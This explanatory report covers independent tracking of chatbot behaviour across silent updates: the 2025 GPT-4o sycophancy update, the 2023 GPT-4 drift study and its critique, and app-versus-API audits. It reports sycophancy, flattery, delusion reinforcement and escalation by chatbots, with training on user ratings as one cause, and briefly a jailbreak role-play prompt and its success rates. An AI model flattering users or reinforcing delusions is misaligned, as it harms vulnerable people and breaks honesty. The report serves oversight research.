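# Independent tracking of chatbot behavior across unannounced updates

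## How a chatbot can change without notice

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and admitted, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had not proactively announced the change.

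The companies that run chatbots (the providers) routinely retrain and adjust them without changing the name on the screen, and users often learn of a change only from the answers. In independent tracking, researchers who do not work for the provider try to detect such changes by repeatedly asking the same product the same questions and comparing the answers. A project that does this over time is called a tracker, and each round of its measurements is called a wave.

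Trackers mostly look for silent updates. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines these as changes to a deployed AI system that materially affect what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The definition covers an undisclosed adjustment to a safety filter if it changes the answers users get, even when the model stays the same, but excludes an overhaul released with a version number and a public notice, however large it is. The GPT-4o update is a borderline case because OpenAI published release notes but admits that they included too little about what had changed.

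### One name, many models

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. Most people use a model through a chat app, a website or phone application in which the provider adds instructions, filters and tools. Programmers and most researchers use the API, an interface through which software sends text to a model and gets text back, usually with much less added. According to its *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began in November 2026 to offer developers the parts of its app that the model alone lacks: web search, the reading of files and links, voice, and a safety check on inputs and outputs.

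A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and its name usually includes a date or number, as in OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias is a stable name, such as "gpt-5", that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Aliases are convenient for programmers because their software gets the newer model without a code change, but anyone who uses an alias to compare behavior across months may be testing different snapshots without knowing it.

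DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" is the best-documented case. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under that name in nineteen months, each dated in the company's log.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | What the log entry reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | better at following instructions |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | reasoning, coding, role-play |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | merger with the company's coding model |
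| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | mathematics, coding, writing |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | a new model |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | reasoning, Chinese writing, search |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | one model with and without a "thinking" mode |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | less mixing of Chinese and English |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | version name only |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | version name only |

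In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name "deepseek-chat" to another model, V4-Flash, and set July 24 as the date to retire the name. A tracker that tested "deepseek-chat" on the first of every month would have missed two of the ten models, because V2.5-1210 lasted sixteen days and V3.1-Terminus lasted a week.

DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these changes, so none was silent. But the entries mostly cover skills and benchmark scores, and none mentions whether the model became more or less likely to agree with users. The V2.5 entry comes closest, describing the model as better aligned with human preferences, which could mean either more or less flattery.

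### The layers behind the name

Replacing the whole model is the crudest way to change a chatbot. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish between changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and differences between the ways people access the chatbot, such as an app or an API. They note that current governance frameworks focus on the model, although many changes happen elsewhere.

**Weights.** A provider can train an existing model further and serve the result under the old name. DeepSeek did this on July 31, 2026, when it redid the final training of "deepseek-v4-flash" but kept the same architecture and size. It updated only the API, not the app. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. Providers can also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and can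 alter its answers. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq, a competing host, does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training, and a few lines can have a large effect, as they did with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In early 2025 Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on the social network X. In February a change to the system prompt shielded the two men from that charge, and xAI attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Then, at about 3:15 in the morning of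 May 14, someone edited the prompt again, and for some hours Grok's replies on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. One such reply, reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was to a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the edit unauthorized and said it had circumvented the company's review process. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count a third altered prompt that year, which xAI blamed on a bad update.

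After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which helps outsiders track changes to the prompts but not to other parts of the system. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the server, a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

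Safety classifiers are separate programs that inspect the user's message, the model's answer or both, and can block either. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not apply that filtering, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. If a provider tightened such a filter, its chatbot would refuse more often, and a tracker could easily mistake this for a change in the model.

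When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models and a router, a component that picks one of them for each message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. The company trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users switch models and which responses they prefer, so the mix of models behind the name can shift without a new release. Within days of the launch, the router also broke for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

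In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another kind of routing, which can send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025). OpenAI later removed the original router for users on its free and $5 plans, making the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes the removal as quiet. By then, two people asking ChatGPT the same question could get answers from different models because one of them paid more.

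**Memory.** Some chat apps keep information from a user's earlier conversations and feed it to the model. OpenAI saw cases in which this made flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Apps can also lose information within a conversation. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, the bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of that session. Users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that spring's complaints to this bug and two other changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning from March 4 to April 7. The other, a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers, lasted four days, and one evaluation later showed that it caused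 a 3% drop. None of the three affected the API, so a researcher testing the same models there would not have detected them.

**Retrieval and tools.** A chatbot that searches the web bases its answers partly on the search results. DeepSeek runs its own search engine, which filters out spam and pages written to manipulate AI systems. If the company changed those filters, answers about current events could change even if the model's weights stayed the same. They could also change without any update, because the web changed.

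Errors in the systems that pass requests to computers can also change a chatbot's behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025. They included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and a fault that put stray characters into its output.

### Why changes can lean toward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice support. A company can cause it unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, the provider scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If thumbs-up clicks are among the signals,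 and people click slightly more often when a chatbot takes their side, training pushes the model toward taking their side. Testing on live users can have the same effect. In an A/B test, the provider gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage, and an agreeable candidate may do well on all of them. OpenAI uses both procedures and acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who rate an answer right away may not find out until much later whether the advice was good.

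Engagement-driven drift is a change in behavior that arises because it raises use, ratings or return visits, whether or not anyone intended it. It overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic from its first day without ever drifting, and a drift toward engagement might show up as more follow-up questions with no added flattery. Many changes are unrelated to engagement. Public evidence suggests that the Grok edits were political and that Anthropic shortened Claude Code's answers because its new model was too wordy.

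### Three questions for an outside observer

Someone tracking a chatbot can ask whether anything has changed, whether its behavior has changed in a direction that matters, and why it changed. These questions are easy to confuse, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

It is hard to establish even that a chatbot has changed, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and give different answers to the same question. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could explain the result just as well.

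A confirmed change may still be harmless or welcome. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80%. A test that only detects difference would flag both this update and the April update that made the model flattering. To tell them apart, a tracker has to measure specific behavior, such as how often the model endorses a bad plan.

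The cause of a change is the hardest thing to determine from outside. The three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An outsider could not have determined from the answers that one cause was a bug and another a deliberate trade of quality for speed.

Providers have data on their own systems that nobody else has, but they still miss problems. OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025 did not include a test for sycophancy. At Anthropic, staff use and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Engagement-driven drift is especially easy to miss, because a provider that judges updates by ratings and usage will see it as an improvement. Both companies later published frank explanations, but they decided when to publish and what to include, and outsiders cannot check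 either account against the systems themselves. Outsiders also cannot rely on published safety evaluations, because they cannot tell whether the version tested is the one in the chat app. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both an API and a chat app, and none discloses which snapshot the app uses.

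## Choosing test questions: the 2023 study of ChatGPT and its critics

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had almost stopped recognizing prime numbers, with its accuracy on their test falling from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that the model had declined, and the paper seemed to confirm it. Some coverage got the result wrong. Fortune (2023), for example, described the percentages as how often GPT-4 was right about a single number, 17077, but the researchers had asked about 500 different numbers. Most of the fall came from the choice of questions, so even readers who understood the test could conclude too much from it.

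### What the study compared

OpenAI's API offered two dated snapshots each of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, one from March and one from June. The researchers sent the same questions to all four. They kept OpenAI's default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to a low 0.1. The first version of the paper covered four tasks. Later in 2023 Chen and colleagues expanded it to eight and replaced the prime-number figures. The revised results were:

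| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 ranges) | correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | direct answers | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
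| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| Programming problems (50) | programs accepted as submitted | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | exact matches | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

The sensitive questions were requests that a chatbot should refuse, and the researchers labeled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of these questions in June than in March, and its refusals shrank from a paragraph of reasons to a one-line apology. The June version was also harder to manipulate. When the researchers put each question inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot with no limits, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered directly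 almost every time in both versions (100% and 96%).

On the opinion questions, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always picked one of the offered answers. The June version usually declined to answer, in one example replying that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. To see how much of that was chance, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

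### The prime-number test

Each prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, often helps a language model reach the right answer. The March version of GPT-4, when asked about 17077, listed the primes to check, stated that none of them divides 17077, and answered yes. The June version answered only "No". GPT-4's average response to the first 500 questions shrank from 821 characters in March to fewer than four in June.

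All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. Within days, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

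A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites,

accuracy = (share of primes called prime + share of composites called composite) ÷ 2.

On a test made up only of primes, accuracy is the share of primes the model identifies as prime. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore scores 100% if that answer is "prime" and 0% if it is "not prime". On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it scores 50% either way.

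| | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% |

In the revised test, the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". It gave that answer for 499 of the 500 composite numbers and 488 of the 500 primes.

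The March GPT-4's score of 84% is harder to interpret, because it is far above what a constant answer can get, yet Narayanan and Kapoor found that the model nearly always said "prime". Both results can be right, because the two teams chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March GPT-4. It would also answer "prime" for every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

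Narayanan and Kapoor also disagreed with Chen and colleagues about whether the March model was reasoning, and both sides quoted its answer about the number 19997. GPT-4 listed every prime up to 139 and stated that none divides 19997, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was imitating a check without running it. Chen and colleagues read eight randomly chosen answers and judged the logic mostly sound. They found the right conclusion in seven, along with some arithmetic errors, such as a claim that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

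Writing out steps helped the March version of GPT-4, which scored 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step and 84.0% with it. The June version scored 51% either way, because it did not follow the instruction.

Chen and colleagues added a second mathematical task, which is better evidence because it has more than two possible answers. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, which leads to 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range, and the right answer was never more than four. The June GPT-4 mostly answered "one" and scored 35.2%, so roughly a third of the ranges contained exactly one. Giving the same answer every time therefore could not have produced the March version's 83.6%. The March model was working out many of these counts, which the June model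 did not do when given the same prompt.

### Formatting marks in the code test

For the programming task, the researchers took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, because their solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data. They asked the models for code only and submitted each response unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepts a program if it runs and passes the tests. The judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 programs in March and 5 in June.

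The June version had begun to put its code between rows of backticks, which chat apps use to display text as code. The judge rejected those responses even if the program inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the test had not measured correctness and had penalized the model for trying to be more helpful. But the score depended on both correctness and format, so nobody could tell from it which had changed.

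In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code and submitted the programs again. GPT-4's total of correct programs stayed at 26 for March and rose from 5 to 35 for June, so the extra text had caused 30 correct June programs to fail. GPT-4's drop of 42 percentage points became a gain of 18, although a difference of nine problems out of 50 is weak evidence of improvement. GPT-3.5 had appeared to fall from 11 correct programs to 1, but its new totals were nearly equal, at 23 and 24.

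Strict format requirements can also make a newer model look better than it is. The Wikipedia search task ran through LangChain, a software framework that requires the model's replies to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the software returned an error. Failures like this probably account for much of GPT-4's jump from 1.2% to 37.8%.

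### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that readers had confused capability with behavior. A capability is something a model can do under at least some prompts, while behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, and that companies then regularly fine-tune it, which costs less and can bring out or suppress those capabilities. They would therefore expect large changes in behavior with little change in capability, and they found nothing in the paper that pointed to a loss of capability. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that later fine-tuning might have included more composite numbers, which would change the model's default answer.

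The happy-number results partly support the critics. When the prompt did not ask for steps, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June, so the newer version was no worse without that instruction. It had lost the habit of writing out steps when told to. But neither team showed that some other prompt would bring the June version back to 83.6%, so the evidence does not rule out a real loss of capability. Companies now also use the later stages of training to build skills such as mathematical reasoning, so a tracker today can't assume that capabilities stay fixed between snapshots.

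The distinction can matter less to users. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that someone whose prompts have stopped working has the same problem in either case, and software built on the API may break. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. He and his coauthors did not claim that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose, a popular theory at the time that the company denied.

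### Which findings survived

The revision replaced the headline figures and cited the critique, but kept the conclusion that a service can change substantially within months while keeping the same name. A shorter workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, kept only the mathematics and code tasks and used the new prime-number figures. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024, according to Price's notice *Journal Article* (2024). In 2026, Zou returned to the question of how long such findings last.

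The results on sensitive and opinion questions withstood criticism best. These questions measure how often a model answers, so they should detect a change in its default behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor also reproduced the finding that the June GPT-4 answered the prime-number questions without writing out steps.

Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and wrote new tests to check. Some of these tests are sounder than others. The most dramatic result came from a test that asked for a yes or no in square brackets, where GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did put its answer in brackets, but it failed because it capitalized the first letter of the word, so this test has the same flaw as the code test.

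Another test used the sensitive questions and told the model not to say "sorry" or mention being an AI. GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Its refusals of these questions rose by only 16 points in the main test, too little to explain the 55-point fall in compliance. GPT-4 followed simple formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, about as well in June as in March. It did worse with pairs of instructions, and its success at adding commas while also removing quotation marks fell by 24 points. The decline was therefore real for some kinds of instruction, though GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

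All of these comparisons are between named snapshots. OpenAI announced the June models on June 13, 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*, two weeks before it pointed the alias "gpt-4" to the new version, and developers could keep using the March version. The release was therefore not silent, but OpenAI promoted new features and lower prices without warning that GPT-4 would stop giving opinions. In an update on July 20, OpenAI conceded that some tasks might get worse in a new version and promised not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated snapshot. The study could not test that promise because it measured how far two versions differ. To find out whether a fixed version changes, a tracker has to measure the same snapshot on different dates.

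### Rules for a question set

A yes-or-no test needs about as many questions with the answer "no" as with the answer "yes". A sycophancy test needs a similar balance of users who are right and users who are wrong. If every user is wrong, a model that contradicts everyone will look perfectly honest. Balance is not enough if most of one half is easy, as with the even numbers, so it helps to score easy and hard questions separately.

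Accuracy on a balanced set doesn't show how strongly the model favors one answer, so a tracker should report two numbers. For the prime test, the first is the share of primes called prime minus the share of composites called prime. It measures how well the model tells them apart, and it is zero for any model whose answers don't depend on the number tested. The second is the average of those two shares, which measures how often the model says "prime". If the March GPT-4 did as well on primes in the revised test as in the first, the difference fell from about 68 points to 2 and the average from about 64% to 1%. In that case, the model had changed its default answer and also stopped distinguishing easy composites from primes.

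Even the first of these numbers measures behavior under only one prompt. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed among the hard problems of evaluation prompt sensitivity, meaning that a result may reflect the prompt's wording more than the model. A tracker can use the same wording in every wave to follow a model's habits, and try several other wordings before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

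Graders should accept correct answers that differ only in format, such as in capital letters or marks around code. They should record these differences in a separate score because a stray mark can break someone's software.

A tracker should also compare answers question by question, since many answers can change while the total score barely does. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Based on these figures, as many as 8% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right.

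That kind of check requires the full text of every response, stored with the prompt, settings, date and snapshot name. Chen and colleagues published theirs, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the experiments easy to reproduce. The experiments are now harder to reproduce. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March GPT-4 snapshot on March 26, 2026 and scheduled the June one for shutdown on October 23. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the June snapshot among upcoming shutdowns. Anyone who wants to grade the 2023 test differently now has to use the saved responses.

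## Choosing where to measure: the chat app or the programming interface

Chen and colleagues made all their comparisons through the API, where a script can send thousands of questions overnight, request a dated snapshot and fix the temperature and system prompt. In a chat app, the provider controls the snapshot, temperature and system prompt, and someone has to enter each question and copy out each answer. But most people use the app, and it can change while the API stays the same, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

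A tracker that tests only the API assumes that the app behaves the same way, or at least that the two change together. Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption and found that it is often wrong.

### The Princeton audit

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the gap between the chat app and the programming interface can be large in conversations with users who are sliding into delusion. The team, based mainly at Princeton, took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a public test of how chatbots handle such users. In five of the messages, the user seems close to mania. For example, one user has slept two hours and noticed the elevators stopping at whatever floor came to mind. Another five messages pursue conspiracy theories, and the last four are open-ended, including one about whether the chatbot is conscious.

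Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. It was told to trust the chatbot and go along with its strange ideas, but not to introduce any. Each opening ran once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-5, in both the app and the API, which made 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the app, research assistants pasted the messages back and forth by hand. They used paid Plus accounts and temporary chats, so that one conversation could not influence the next. For the API, the team used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and two aliases that OpenAI offers for testing the models in ChatGPT.

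Two research assistants and a fixed snapshot of GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviors. Four were negative: sycophancy (overt praise or flattery), escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice. The positive ones were pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer subject and referring the user to outside help. Graders gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The scores below are the human graders' average total strength per reply.

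| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Help referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative score was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, and more than half of that gap came from delusion reinforcement. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app, but the difference of 0.31 is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy hardly differed between the app and the API for either model, so anyone tracking only sycophancy might have wrongly concluded that the API was a good substitute for the app.

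In the app, GPT-5's negative score was less than a third of GPT-4o's, and its sycophancy score was about half. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. This slightly overstates the frequency, because a single strong instance counts as three, so there were at most 0.78 instances per turn. Even so, GPT-5 scored higher on flattery than on pushback.

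Conversation length also mattered. In the app, the two models reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's kept increasing until near the end. A tracker that tests only single prompts would miss most of these differences.

GPT-4o may have been so much milder in the app because it did not write all the replies there. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state in an entry for October 3, 2025 that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this routing happens through the API. One of their assistants noted a GPT-4o conversation in the app that was calming for about five turns and then suddenly began to escalate, as might happen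 if the router switched the conversation back to GPT-4o. This explanation is only a guess, but a tracker can check for routing by asking ChatGPT at the end of a conversation which model is active.

### A reversal in two months

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's original results from August, soon after GPT-5's launch. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. They concluded that a model can change dramatically while its name and version stay the same, which would make safety tests nearly worthless.

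The version behind the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" probably changed, even though the name stayed the same. The endpoint was an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. On October 3, OpenAI announced an update for people in distress, which replaced that snapshot. Kirgis and colleagues leave this update out of their timeline of ChatGPT's changes in 2025.

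OpenAI's own tests show a similar reversal. On difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, 27% of the August 15 version's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 93% for the October 3 version. On conversations about emotional dependence, compliance rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models had handled badly, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also taught the model to de-escalate and to guide people toward professional care, behaviors that count as positive in the audit.

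The announced update is therefore the most likely cause, provided that the October tests ran after the 3rd. ChatGPT users had notice of the update, but developers had less information because the entry mentions a rollout to ChatGPT and not the API. Entries for later updates, such as those of February 10 and May 28, 2026, mention both.

The August data came from a separate run by Sam Paech, who created Spiral-Bench and is also a coauthor of the audit, and some difference between the two setups could have affected the scores. But such a difference would probably have changed GPT-4o's API results too, and those were about the same on both dates. Each model had only 14 conversations on each date, though a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

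The size of the swing is less certain. The comparison relied on the GPT-5 grader alone, and human graders reading the same October conversations gave GPT-5 a positive score only 2.6 times its negative one. The human graders agreed only moderately with each other. Their correlation was 0.41 across all behaviors on individual replies, 0.52 when the behaviors were grouped into positive and negative, and 0.21 for sycophancy. Averaging over hundreds of replies removes some of that noise, and the audit's main results hold whichever grader is used, but small differences in sycophancy from a study like this deserve little weight.

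### How far apart the app and the API can be

The broadest comparison comes from Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompts, within seconds of each other, to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, five times each. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and API answers were slightly more consistent between runs.

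Sycophancy showed by far the largest gap. The test used 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. In each pair, the writer is in the right in one post and in the wrong in a rewritten version of it. A model fails a pair if it sides with the writer both times, and its score is the percentage of pairs it passes.

| System | API | Chat app | API with an approximate system prompt |
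| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 70.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | 44.2 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 68.1 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 66.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6 | 78.8 | not tested |

Six of the seven systems took the user's side more often in the app than through the programming interface (API). Claude Haiku scored as less sycophantic than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but much more sycophantic in the app.

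The last column shows the results when publicly circulated system prompts were added to imitate the app. This worked well for GPT 5.4 Thinking, but it hardly changed the results for Claude Sonnet, overshot for Gemini, and moved Claude Opus and GPT 5.3 Instant in the wrong direction. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap either, though Wang and colleagues tested this on only two benchmarks, both unrelated to sycophancy. They also could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same model, so different weights may explain some of the gap.

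Other studies found differences between the app and the API in both directions. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility in answers from the API than in those from the app, although one might expect companies to restrict the app more tightly.

A steady gap between the app and the API would not matter much to a tracker, because if the app always scored ten points lower, the API would still show every change. The best evidence that the gap changes comes from *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Almeida and Pina, 2026). The researchers tested both routes in four waves between October 2025 and February 2026, asking chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that stretches evolutionary biology into an argument for ethnic nationalism.

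In the first wave, Grok 4's answers on the web ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they all fell between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8, so tracking only the API would have missed the shift. xAI documented no change, though Elon Musk had shared a post on November 7 about an update to Grok's system prompts. The web version's answers had changed again by February 2026, when Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API but answered 0 in 13 of 15 web runs. The first two waves were exploratory and the study used only one contested statement, but the shift from 10–92 to 70–75 is hard to explain without some change to the app.

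Scarso and colleagues also stopped using OpenRouter, an intermediary, after its results differed by up to 10 points from those of the providers' own APIs. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter throughout, so it could account for part of the gap they found between app and API.

### Ways of sampling the app

**Manual copying** needs no special software and raises the fewest problems with terms of service, because a person is typing into an ordinary account. But it takes a lot of labor. The Princeton audit required pasting and grading 560 app replies by hand, and 17 undergraduates helped with the coding. This work keeps samples small, so they miss rare behavior and modest changes.

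**Automated accounts** allow much larger samples. Wang and colleagues wrote software that opens a new chat, selects the model, types the prompt and saves the whole page. They limited it to 150 questions every three hours to reduce the load on providers' systems and avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, one pass through their roughly 1,460 prompts takes about 29 hours, and the 200 posts in the sycophancy test take about four. The software types its prompts because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment, which can also happen to people testing by hand. The software can stop working if a provider redesigns the page or blocks it. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research.

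Users can also donate their past conversations. These logs contain real questions and reflect whatever memory, subscription and experiments applied to each user. The researcher never queries the service, so rules on automation matter less than the donors' consent and privacy. But donors don't ask the same questions every month, so if sycophancy rises in the logs, the donors or their problems may have changed instead of the chatbot. A tracker could avoid this problem by choosing a fixed set of donated questions and asking them again in every wave. Many conversations are also too short to show slow escalation. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 2.5 turns in WildChat, a widely used collection of real conversations.

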